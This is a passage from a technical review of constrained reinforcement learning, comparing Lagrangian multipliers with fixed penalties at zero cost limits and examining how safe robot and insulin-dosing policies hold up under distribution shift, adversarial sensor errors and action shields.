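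$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

This is a penalty method without a multiplier. As n grows, the problem approaches one in which the best policy never exceeds the budget, provided that such a policy exists.

The designer still has to choose n, but the exact value seems to matter little. Sootla and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 100,000 on a double-pendulum balancing task with a budget of 40. The 95th percentile of episode cost stayed between 39.4 and 39.7, and the average task score between 72 and 84. Even n = 0 mostly worked, because an agent that exceeds the budget then gets no further reward. The two largest values produced some extra outliers, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

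A single policy can also work with several budgets. An agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could run with a budget of 40, 60 or 80 without retraining, whereas an ordinary fixed penalty needs a new λ for each limit.

A policy can also meet an average limit without limiting cost in every episode. On the double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO satisfied the limit on average, but they learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and avoid cost from others, so some of their episodes resembled those of unconstrained TRPO.

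Sootla and colleagues also used a simplified version of Safety Gym's Goal task, with one fixed hazard near the goal and a budget of 20. These are the results for the Point robot, taken from training:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no limit | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| TRPO with PID | 2.90 | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
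| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| Limit on tail cost | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian, PID and CPO all met the limit on average, but at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté avoided this, and its return was only slightly lower, well within the variation between runs. It wasn't perfectly safe, because its mean cost was 0.19. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, so the remaining 1% or fewer must have averaged 19 or more.

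The agent with a limit on tail cost came close, but its 99th-percentile cost was still above the budget. Tail costs are hard to estimate because a batch of 30 episodes contains only one or two from the worst 5%.

This table is poor evidence for Sootla and colleagues' finding that PID did no better than TRPO-Lagrangian. They set the budget near the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so agents could meet it on average without any penalty. Neither update rule was therefore likely to raise λ much.

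In another of their tasks, a robot arm had to avoid a region of space. The limit was a real restriction there, because unconstrained TRPO had a mean cost of 18 against a limit of 10. PID's 99th-percentile cost was 10.9, compared with 14.9 for TRPO-Lagrangian, at almost the same return. This favours PID slightly, but neither method had converged by the end of training.

### Why λ can't fall when the limit is zero

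An ordinary Lagrangian method lowers λ only when cost is below the limit, which can't happen if the limit is zero. The update becomes

$$\lambda_K = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{k<K} J_C(\pi_k),$$

so λ is a running total of every cost since training began.

Suppose η is 0.001 and a robot has an average cost of 50 for its first 100 updates, then learns to keep it at 1. With a limit of 25, λ rises to 2.5 and falls back to zero about 104 updates later. With a limit of zero, λ rises to 5 and then keeps rising slowly. If the algorithm divides its objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues recommend, the untrained policy's high costs reduce the reward's weight to 17%, and it doesn't recover for the rest of the run.

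A limit of zero also weakens the theory behind Lagrangian methods. The proof by Paternain and colleagues that the duality gap is zero requires some policy with a cost strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a cost below zero. A suitable finite λ may therefore not exist. For example, if the best return at cost C is $2\sqrt{C}$, an agent penalized λ per unit of cost settles at a cost of $1/\lambda^2$. This is 0.04 when λ is 5 and 0.01 when λ is 10, but no finite λ brings it to zero.

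On a straight frontier, a finite λ is enough to make a cost-free policy best. If each unit of cost adds 0.2 to the return, any λ above 0.2 will do. Raising λ further doesn't change which policy is best, because a policy with no cost incurs no penalty, so an excessive λ is harmless in theory. But it causes trouble during learning, when the agent's random exploration keeps causing occasional costs. A robot that hasn't yet learned to drive safely can lower its cost most easily by staying away from everything, and it then has little reason to return because reward carries so little weight.

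As violations approach zero, the agent also loses data it needs. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safer policy produces fewer examples of violations, so its estimates of what is dangerous get worse, which makes the policy less safe. If one episode in 200 contains an unsafe step, about 86% of 30-episode batches contain none.

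### Seven tasks at a limit of zero

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained ten existing algorithms with the limit set to zero. They used level 2 navigation tasks and speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. Each cell below gives the return, the mean cost and the share of episodes with no cost, in that order.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CPO | SB-TRPO |
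|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, Car | 8.7, 22, 86% | 13, 18, 81% | 1.3, 27, 91% | 1.0, 1.0, 99% | 7.5, 0.3, 99% |
| Push, Point | −0.5, 27, 59% | −0.7, 9.3, 78% | −3.4, 13, 79% | −1.6, 5.8, 77% | 0.4, 8.0, 79% |
| Goal, Point | 2.8, 42, 47% | 0.1, 17, 79% | −2.3, 17, 81% | −1.5, 9.3, 86% | 2.4, 18, 68% |
| Speed limit, Hopper | 890, 2.9, 58% | 160, 2.1, 60% | 1,000, 0.1, 84% | 880, 0, 100% | 860, 0, 100% |
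| Speed limit, Swimmer | 40, 6.5, 57% | 21, 6.3, 33% | 0.7, 0, 95% | −3.8, 0, 99% | 49, 0.9, 98% |

A limit of zero didn't guarantee a cost below 25. PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 42 on the Goal task with the Point robot and 54 with the Car robot. Several of the safer agents barely attempted the task. A negative return on Goal or Push means the agent tended to move away from the target. In videos of the Goal task with the Car robot, CPO agents avoided the area containing the objects.

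The Circle results give a real example of rare disasters. The PID agents had no cost in 91% of episodes but a mean cost of 27, so their unsafe episodes must have averaged about 300. CPO is much safer, with a mean cost of 1.0, although its share of cost-free episodes differs from PID's by only eight percentage points.

Wagner and colleagues write that multipliers "can only increase" at a zero limit. This is true of the plain method but not quite of PID, whose proportional term falls when cost falls. PID's integral term, however, can only increase, like the plain multiplier. With the integral gain of 0.01 used here, an average cost of 20 over 1,000 updates would raise that term to 200 unless the software capped it. This growth may be why PID earned less reward than either plain Lagrangian method on all five navigation tasks.

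CPO has no running total, but its updates can keep it too cautious. Suppose a robot can reach its goal only through a corridor, where it sometimes turns the wrong way and hits a hazard. The robot can lower its cost by learning to turn correctly or by entering the corridor less often. While it might still turn the wrong way, entering more often raises cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely. Wagner and colleagues prove this for a two-step example with a zero limit. If the untrained robot enters 10% of the time, it can never get more than 10% of the best safe return.

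Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. If the trust region allows cost to fall from 40 to 30, the update must bring it to 32.5 or below. If the requirement is raised to 100%, the method becomes CPO.

SB-TRPO was the best compromise on most tasks, but its cost wasn't close to zero on the hard ones. On Goal, about a third of its episodes had unsafe steps, and its mean cost was higher than CPO's. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they chose the 75% after a search, while the other algorithms kept the default settings of the SafePO library. They blame the Lagrangian methods' results partly on the starting value of λ, but they report only one starting value, 0.001.

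### A small limit, or a penalty in disguise

A designer who wants zero cost could train with a small positive limit, which allows λ to fall again. Wagner and colleagues tried a limit of 15 on four tasks. On the Goal task with Point, CPO began to earn reward, but its share of cost-free episodes fell from 86% to 69%. Its "safe return", which counts unsafe episodes as zero, rose from −1.3 to 0.3. Reward constrained policy optimization, the adaptive method of Tessler and colleagues, had a safe return of 1.0 and 71% cost-free episodes, compared with 1.6 and 68% for SB-TRPO.

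The same limit of 15 worked very badly on the Swimmer task, where CPO incurred a cost in almost every episode, as the limit permits. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires a tolerance of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, 10 on Push with Point, and well below 1 on the Circle and speed-limit tasks. The limit then has to be tuned for each task, as λ was, and no longer describes what the designer wants.

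Their results also include something close to a test of a fixed penalty. When the limit is zero, an exact penalty, $\kappa(J_C - d)_+$, becomes $\kappa J_C$, an ordinary penalty on all cost. P3O uses an exact penalty, and in these runs κ increased gradually to 10 and then stayed there. P3O and SB-TRPO were the only algorithms with a positive average return on all seven tasks.

| Task | P3O return | P3O cost | Cost-free episodes |
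|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, Car | 7.6 | 11 | 94% |
| Push, Point | 0.3 | 15 | 78% |
| Goal, Point | 0.05 | 36 | 64% |
| Speed limit, Hopper | 110 | 0.03 | 98% |
| Speed limit, Swimmer | 110 | 0.2 | 88% |

P3O earned a far higher return than any other method on the Swimmer task, and its cost was low. On the Goal task, its mean cost was twice TRPO-Lagrangian's and its return was close to zero. One untuned value of κ isn't enough to show how well a fixed penalty could do, but keeping the penalty from rising evidently didn't solve the harder tasks.

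### Evidence from limits at every state

Zhang and colleagues had tested a zero limit three years earlier. In their Stabilization task, a cart keeps a pole upright and incurs a cost whenever the pole leans or swings too far. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian failed to improve their policies with a limit of zero, and their costs stayed above zero.

They also tried different fixed penalties on this task to show how hard it is to balance safety and performance that way. Both tests cover the same simple task, so they illustrate these problems but don't measure how common the problems are.

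A Lagrangian version of the off-policy algorithm TD3 solved the same task with only 0.03% of its steps unsafe when the limit was a predicted future cost of 0.1, averaged over stored experience. Without a limit, 12.9% of TD3's steps were unsafe, and its return was 238, slightly above the Lagrangian version's 232. Multipliers can therefore produce nearly cost-free policies. But this agent differed from the failed ones in both its learning algorithm and its limit, so it's unclear which change mattered.

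Zhang and colleagues propose a method that relies on a constant coefficient. During training, it applies an exact penalty with κ = 5 to predicted future cost above 0.1. Then, whenever the agent proposes an action that its cost predictor considers unsafe, the program adjusts the action in up to 20 small steps until the prediction is acceptable. These are the results on a task where a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit:

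| Method | Return | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no limit | 1,382 | 95% |
| TD3 with one multiplier | 897 | 27% |
| TD3 with a multiplier for each state | 979 | 1.1% |
| Fixed κ = 5, no action adjustment | 1,016 | 5.1% |
| Fixed κ = 5 with action adjustment | 966 | 0.6% |

The fixed coefficient alone was much safer than a single adaptive multiplier and collected more reward. A separate multiplier for each state was safer than the coefficient alone. Tuning κ was easy because all sufficiently large values gave nearly identical learning curves. Zhang and colleagues used the same value for all six tasks. Adjusting the actions makes the agent about five times slower at choosing them, but it can still make 400 decisions per second.

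### When a large penalty is enough

The case for a fixed reward penalty is strongest when the designer will accept no unsafe steps. Any λ above a threshold then works, so the designer doesn't have to find the one value that meets a limit exactly. A Lagrange multiplier adds complexity for less benefit here, because with a limit of zero it is a penalty that starts too low and rises only when the agent violates the constraint.

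A simple argument gives a sufficient penalty if an unsafe step ends the episode. Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ per step, let D be the longest expected time to finish an episode, and let C be the smallest difference in the probability of failure between any two policies that differ in risk. The riskier policy can gain at most $(r_{\max} - r_{\min})D$ in reward, and a penalty P costs it at least PC more. The safest policy is therefore best if

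$$P > \frac{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,D}{C}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 100, a penalty above 200 is enough if C is 0.5, but if C is 0.01, the penalty has to be above 10,000.

A designer rarely knows D or C, so Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, let the agent work out the penalty. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the future reward it expects from there. The penalty for an unsafe step is the difference between these two values. The method adds no settings to tune, and it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the reward.

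Suppose the best state is worth 12 and the worst −3. The penalty is the difference, 15. If the robot has a 50% chance of crashing from the worst state, the penalty lowers that state's value, which widens the gap and raises the penalty again, until it settles at 30. With a 90% chance of crashing, it settles at 150. The penalty therefore grows when danger is harder to escape, as the formula requires. Like a Lagrangian multiplier, it changes during training, but it depends on the gap between the best and worst state values rather than on how far cost exceeds a limit.

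A penalty above the threshold makes the agent minimise risk, however much reward it loses. If a delivery robot crashes on 1% of trips and could reduce this to 0.9% by skipping most of its deliveries, it will skip them. Most owners would not want that and would be better off with a limit of 1% or a penalty that reflects the cost of a crash.

Experiments with an earlier version of this penalty used TRPO and Safety Gym's level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, modified to end each episode at the first contact with a hazard. Robots trained with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO under limits of zero rushed for the goal and often failed. The learned penalty made failures much less frequent, and the robot still reached the goal, though with a lower return.

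A second comparison gave TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO the customary limit of 25, which isn't a fair test on the altered task. The episode ends at the first unsafe step, so its cost can't exceed 1 and the limit has no effect. A limit of 0.01 would have been more informative. Mean cost here equals the probability of failure, so that limit would have allowed 1% of episodes to fail and let λ decrease again after a run of safe episodes.

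On the original task, where episodes always last 1,000 steps, the limit of 25 does restrict the agent, but it still permits 25 unsafe steps per episode, whereas the learned penalty discourages every one. The penalised agent explored more safely than the other two, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The argument for the penalty depends on an unsafe step ending the episode, but here the robot is penalised again for every step it spends in a hazard. It can also avoid the penalty by staying away from hazards until the episode ends, even if that means never reaching the goal.

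## Does compliance hold in unseen environments?

All the costs reported so far come from the same kind of environment the agent trained in. Safety Gym changes the layout in every episode, but the types of hazard, the robot and its sensors stay the same. A deployed robot may face a more crowded floor, a worn wheel, a misaligned sensor or people who behave differently from the simulated ones.

The limit applies to the average cost over layouts from the training generator, and a designer can estimate that average well by running episodes on a thousand new layouts from the same generator. If the floor or the motors change, which is a kind of distribution shift, the average changes too, and more tests in the original simulator can't measure by how much.

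### Why an average limit may not carry over

Suppose 80% of the training layouts are easy and 20% are hard. A policy has a cost of 10 on the easy ones and 85 on the hard ones, so its mean cost is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 85 = 25, exactly at the limit. If the robot then moves to a building where half the layouts are hard, its mean cost rises to 47.5, although only the mix of layouts has changed. With a share p of hard layouts, the mean cost is 10 + 75p, so the policy exceeds the limit whenever p is above 20%.

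A policy with a cost of 25 on every layout would also have met the limit in training, and this change wouldn't affect it. But a limit on average cost doesn't favour such an even policy, and maximising return often leads to an uneven one. An agent penalised λ per unit of cost will accept another unit wherever it adds more than λ to the return. Its cost therefore builds up in the layouts where shortcuts add the most return, which may well be the crowded ones. This is true whether λ is fixed or adaptive.

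The best policy for the training environment usually has no room below the cost limit either. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a problem "tempting" if some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best feasible one. They prove that the best feasible policy for such a problem has an expected cost equal to the limit. If its expected cost were lower, the agent could follow the unsafe policy in a small, random fraction of episodes and raise its expected return without exceeding the limit. The two-policy robot's best mixture is an example. Any change in the environment that raises such a policy's expected cost, even slightly, puts it over the limit.

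### What remains of λ after training

During training, a Lagrangian method would raise λ in the harder building until cost was back at 25. After training, nothing updates λ. The finished policy is normally a network that turns observations into action probabilities, and it includes neither λ nor the limit. The policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is an exception because it takes λ as an input, but someone then has to keep measuring cost while the robot works.

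Once frozen, a Lagrangian policy is therefore the same kind of object as a penalty-trained policy. If two training runs produce the same network, the results will behave identically in any given environment, however λ reached its final value. If the runs produce only similar policies and a similar λ, there is no general reason to expect one policy to handle a changed environment better than the other.

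The two methods may still differ in how far below the limit they finish. In the two-policy example, a fixed λ of 0.3 makes the robot drive cautiously all the time, at a cost of 10. If a busier floor doubles every cost, this robot's cost rises to 20, which is still within the limit, while the best mixture's cost rises from 25 to 50. The excessive penalty accidentally provides a safety margin, but a fixed penalty that is too small has the opposite effect. A designer can get the same margin deliberately by training a Lagrangian agent with a limit of 10.

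When the limit is easy to meet in training, the Lagrangian multiplier falls to zero, and the agent has no incentive to reduce its cost further. A fixed penalty still discourages every unsafe step, even when the cost is far below the limit, so it may leave a larger margin if costs rise in an unseen environment.

The way an agent's behavior develops during training could also affect whether it complies in a new environment. Spoor and colleagues found that agents with an adaptive λ pursued reward first and reduced their constraint cost later, while agents with a well-chosen fixed λ were cautious from the start. The adaptive agent probably spends more time among hazards early on, so it gets more practice at escaping them. But it may also keep fast habits that are safe only with the training floor's friction. The cautious agent has less experience inside hazards but may have learned to stay farther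 away from them. These are guesses, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. None of the robustness studies below compares a fixed-penalty agent with a Lagrangian agent under the same environmental change.

The two methods clearly differ if training can resume in the new environment. A Lagrangian method adjusts λ toward a new value that meets the old limit, whereas a designer using a fixed penalty has to search for a suitable value again. The old penalty could be far off, since the best fixed value varied widely between tasks in Spoor and colleagues' sweep.

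### Changed bodies

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a simulated body changes after training. The researchers first trained agents with a learned multiplier on ten tasks, and the agents met their limits on average. They then altered one physical property at a time, such as the length of a pole the agent had to balance or of a walking robot's torso. As the changes grew, return fell and the agents exceeded their limits by more.

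They also trained agents to prepare for such changes. At each step, the agent acted in the normal simulator, and the program calculated where the same action would have led in three altered simulators. The critics then learned from the worst of these outcomes. One variant of the method used the lowest predicted reward, another used the highest predicted cost, and a third used both.

The main comparison covered six tasks with five seeds each and tested every agent on nine or ten altered bodies it had not trained with. The table gives average return followed by average excess cost per time step for two underlying learning algorithms.

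| Training | D4PG | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 673, 0.18 | 599, 0.19 |
| Worst-case reward | 708, 0.17 | 686, 0.19 |
| Worst-case cost | 684, 0.11 | 674, 0.12 |
| Worst-case reward and cost | 734, 0.10 | 752, 0.10 |

An excess of 0.18 is large, because four of the tasks had limits of 0.1 or 0.115. If the other tasks had similar limits, the ordinary agents' average cost was well over twice the limit. Preparing for the worst reward raised return but hardly reduced the excess. Preparing for the worst cost reduced it by over a third, and doing both also gave the highest return, although returns varied widely between runs. Even the best agents' average cost was nearly double the limit.

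In one task, Mankowitz and colleagues used DMPO to train a walking robot under an ordinary constraint. The robot soon met its limit in the normal simulator, so its multiplier λ quickly dropped to 0, and by the end of training the agent was maximising reward alone. When the researchers changed the length of the robot's thighs, it satisfied the constraint poorly. The agents that prepared for the worst cost kept a positive multiplier and met the limit with the altered thighs, though their cost was so far below it that the researchers thought they might be too cautious. A fixed penalty might also have kept up the pressure to reduce cost, but the experiment didn't include one.

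### Misleading sensors

Liu and colleagues changed what the robot observed, but not the robot or its surroundings. Their main agents used PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. In the Run task, the agent earns reward for speed but incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves its track. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving in a circle that extends beyond a permitted zone. Each task had versions for a car, a drone and a four-legged ant.

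After training, an attacking program could shift each number in the agent's observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two. One attacker chose the readings that would lead to the highest predicted cost, and another chose those that would lead to the highest predicted reward. The second attacker also pushes the agent towards breaking the limit because, in a tempting problem, behaviour that breaks the limit can earn more reward than behaviour that stays within it.

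The agents had almost no cost without an attack. The table shows mean cost under whichever of these two attackers did more harm, for the original agents and for agents trained against the reward-maximising attacker. The last column gives return without an attack, before and after this adversarial training.

| Task and robot | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked | Cost, attacked after adversarial training | Return |
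|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, car | 0.2 | 184 | 0.04 | 561 → 498 |
| Run, drone | 0 | 79 | 6.6 | 346 → 226 |
| Run, ant | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 | 703 → 596 |
| Circle, car | 1.3 | 89 | 2.2 | 447 → 275 |
| Circle, drone | 4.6 | 24 | 6.8 | 707 → 358 |
| Circle, ant | 4.5 | 81 | 5.7 | 187 → 123 |

In the car's Run task, both attacks also raised the return from 561 to 625. An operator monitoring only task performance would have seen an improvement while the cost rose from nearly zero to 184.

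These are worst cases, and ordinary sensor noise should do less damage. A third attack, which disturbed the car's readings only near danger and was aimed at the largest change in behaviour rather than the highest cost, raised the cost in the Run task to just 3.7. But training with ordinary noise does not protect against the worst cases. A car trained with random errors in its observations still had a cost of 184 under the two stronger attacks, no better than before.

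Adversarial training worked much better, but it reduced return by between 11% and 49%. It also requires more computation, because the program has to compute an attack while it collects experience. Liu and colleagues increased the size of the errors gradually, since a strong attacker at the start might have kept the agent from exploring.

Their theory explains why small errors can matter so much. Suppose an observation is wrong by at most ε at a single step. The resulting rise in expected future cost is at most

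$$2L\varepsilon\Big(p\,C + \frac{\gamma\,C}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its observations, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step, C is the largest cost per step and γ is the discount factor. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, one wrong reading can add up to 9.9. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, which covers everything that might go wrong after the first bad action.

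A longer version of the bound covers errors at every step and applies to any feasible policy. It contains no λ, so a smooth policy that keeps its distance from danger has some protection whichever method produced it. In further tests, Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with FOCOPS, with a Lagrangian version of SAC, and with a method that doesn't use policy gradients were also unsafe under strong attacks, so the weakness isn't limited to PID control.

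### From one patient to nine

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) is the broadest comparison of constrained methods under distribution shift. The researchers trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes, then tested them on simulated patients whose bodies responded differently. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low within hours, while too little leaves it high.

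The researchers trained separate policies for a child, an adolescent and an adult in each of three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. This made nine policies per algorithm. They trained each policy on one patient for five million steps, with three random seeds, then tested it without further learning on the nine other patients in the same age group. The unseen patients differed in traits that the agent couldn't observe directly, such as how strongly insulin affected them.

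The cost limit in training was 100 per simulated day, but the published comparison uses two clinical measures instead of cost. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the risk index gives more weight to dangerous highs and lows. The paper's examples of safety requirements are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. All the tests, including those on the training patients, lasted seven simulated days, so test length doesn't explain the difference between the columns.

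| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
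| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

(CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, CUP projects each new policy back towards the permitted set, and RCPO is the reward constrained policy optimization of Tessler and colleagues.)

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients but failed both on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training. With PPO-Lagrangian, the average time a patient spent outside the safe range rose from three and a half hours a day to about six. Time in the safe range fell by 8.9 percentage points for RCPO and 8.4 for TRPO-Lagrangian, although Kwon and colleagues describe the loss as more than 10%. These were the smallest losses among the seven, but they don't show that the two methods generalise better, because there were only three seeds and results varied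 by several points.

The study has no fixed-penalty baseline. RCPO subtracts a weighted cost from reward, but the weight is a multiplier that adapts during training. All eight agents had something like a fixed penalty as well as a constraint, because their reward included a bonus for actions that lowered predicted clinical risk over the next two hours. The cost used the same risk formula. Combining the two didn't prevent the decline.

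Training on a single patient is also a very hard test of generalisation. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients is often scarce. An agent trained on one patient cannot learn which parts of its policy depend on that patient, whereas a Safety Gym agent sees thousands of layouts. The size of the drop may therefore be a poor guide to how robots trained on varied conditions would perform.

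### A filter on unsafe actions

Without retraining the policy, Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks actions before the patient carries them out. A separate network predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for every combination of the most likely insulin doses and possible meals. The network adapts to each patient by fitting a weighted combination of learned glucose patterns to that patient's data.

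The shield lowers an action's log-probability by 5, 10 or 15 if the action seems likely to take glucose too low or too high. Even a reduction of 5 divides the action's odds by about 150, which makes a bad choice unlikely but not impossible. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield pushes the agent to give rescue carbohydrates and withhold insulin.

The table shows the change in time in range on unseen patients, in percentage points.

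| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

The paper's headline gain of 13–14% for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian applies only to type 2 patients with a pump. Judging by the averages in the main results, 2 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and condition met both clinical requirements without the shield, and 14 did with it, leaving ten that still failed. In patients without a pump, glucose varied more with the shield than without it under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, perhaps because rescue meals caused sudden rises.

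Predicting ahead seems essential. A simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on commercial insulin pumps, cut the rate of low-glucose events under PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 patients from 13.3% to 3.5%. But it raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and the risk index from 5.5 to 9.4. The predictive shield cut low-glucose events almost as much, to 4.0%, with high-glucose events at 2.4%. The predictive shield couldn't make up for a bad policy, however, because it mostly chooses among actions to which the policy already assigns a high probability.

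The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its predictor. The shield sets its lower boundary at 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the predictor overestimates glucose by no more than 10 throughout the two hours, an action that the shield permits won't take the patient below 70. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average prediction error was about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump, but 30 for children with type 1. A margin of 10 is far too small for the guarantee to be very useful for those children. A distribution shift can therefore cause the shield to fail in the same way as the policy, by making what it learned inaccurate.

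Some shields avoid learned predictions. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their agent never breaks its safety rules if it starts from a safe position. The proof requires the designer to supply a model that includes every possible outcome of each action and a fallback controller known to be safe. This is feasible in the small grid worlds of their experiments but much harder for a human body or a crowded warehouse.

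### Preparing for change

The obvious remedy is to vary the conditions during training. An ordinary Lagrangian method can do this, but it will control the average cost over all the conditions, so the problem with easy and hard layouts returns. If 80% of the training floors are normal and 20% are slippery, λ may settle at a value that permits high costs on the slippery ones. The designer can avoid this by constraining the cost in the worst condition, as Mankowitz and colleagues tried to do, or by letting the agent work out which condition it is in.

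Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, took the second approach with the Point and Car robots in Safety-Gymnasium. They varied gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia between 0.3 and 1.7 in training, then tested with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 and with more obstacles. A model learns to predict the robot's next position as a weighted sum of several basic patterns of movement. As the robot drives, the program recalculates the weights from the robot's recent movements, and both the policy and a shield use these weights as a description of current conditions.

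The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each will lead and subtracts a safety margin based on how wrong recent predictions have been. It then picks one of the actions that still look safe, or the least bad one if none do. To save time, it checks actions only when the robot is near an obstacle, which happened about 7–29% of the time, depending on the task. The combined method made episodes 5–45% slower to run.

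Under the new conditions, the combined method had low costs and high returns on all the tasks. CPO also kept costs low but had lower returns, while results for PPO-Lagrangian and several others varied widely. These baselines received the true values of gravity, friction and the other parameters, which the combined method had to infer. But all the agents trained for only two million steps and with a cost limit of zero, which prevents an ordinary Lagrange multiplier from falling. The baselines already struggled to combine safety and reward in training, so some of their trouble may come from this set-up rather than the new conditions.

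This study also comes closest to testing a fixed penalty under a shift. Besides the shield, Kwon and colleagues added a safety term with a constant weight to RCPO's reward estimate, and this version did well under the new conditions even without the shield. But RCPO's own multiplier kept adapting during training, so the test doesn't show how the constant term would have performed alone.

The theoretical guarantee is modest. If the predictor's error exceeds its margin with probability δ, and the shield has no safe action available in a fraction q of cases, the long-run rate of unsafe steps is at most

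$$\delta + q(1-\delta).$$

The experiments set δ to 2%. Even if a safe action is always available, that allows an average of up to 20 unsafe steps per 1,000, only slightly below the usual limit of 25. If no safe action exists 1% of the time, the bound rises to about 30.

Constrained meta-learning aims for a stronger guarantee while the agent adapts. In meta-learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, let the agent violate constraints in a simulator but require every policy it tries in the real task to satisfy them. In the simulator, the algorithm collects a varied set of tasks and learns a good policy for each, along with one policy that is safe in all of them. For a failure probability of 5%, it starts by sampling about 3,600 tasks. In the real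 task, the agent starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in more rewarding ones.

Feasibility here refers to expected cost, as it did for the two-policy robot's mixture, so the cost of individual episodes can be well above the limit. The agent also can't choose the best mixture immediately, because it has to learn each policy's cost in the new task from experience.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, the agent reaches a nearly optimal policy without ever using one that violates the constraint. The number of trials it needs depends on how varied the family of tasks is rather than on the number of possible states, which would be enormous for a real robot. In their grid-world experiments, the method learned faster than the constrained baselines while staying safe. They assume that in every task some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin, and that the real task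 comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. For a robot trained on a range of floor frictions, the guarantee could cover a new floor within that range, but not ice if the simulator never included any.
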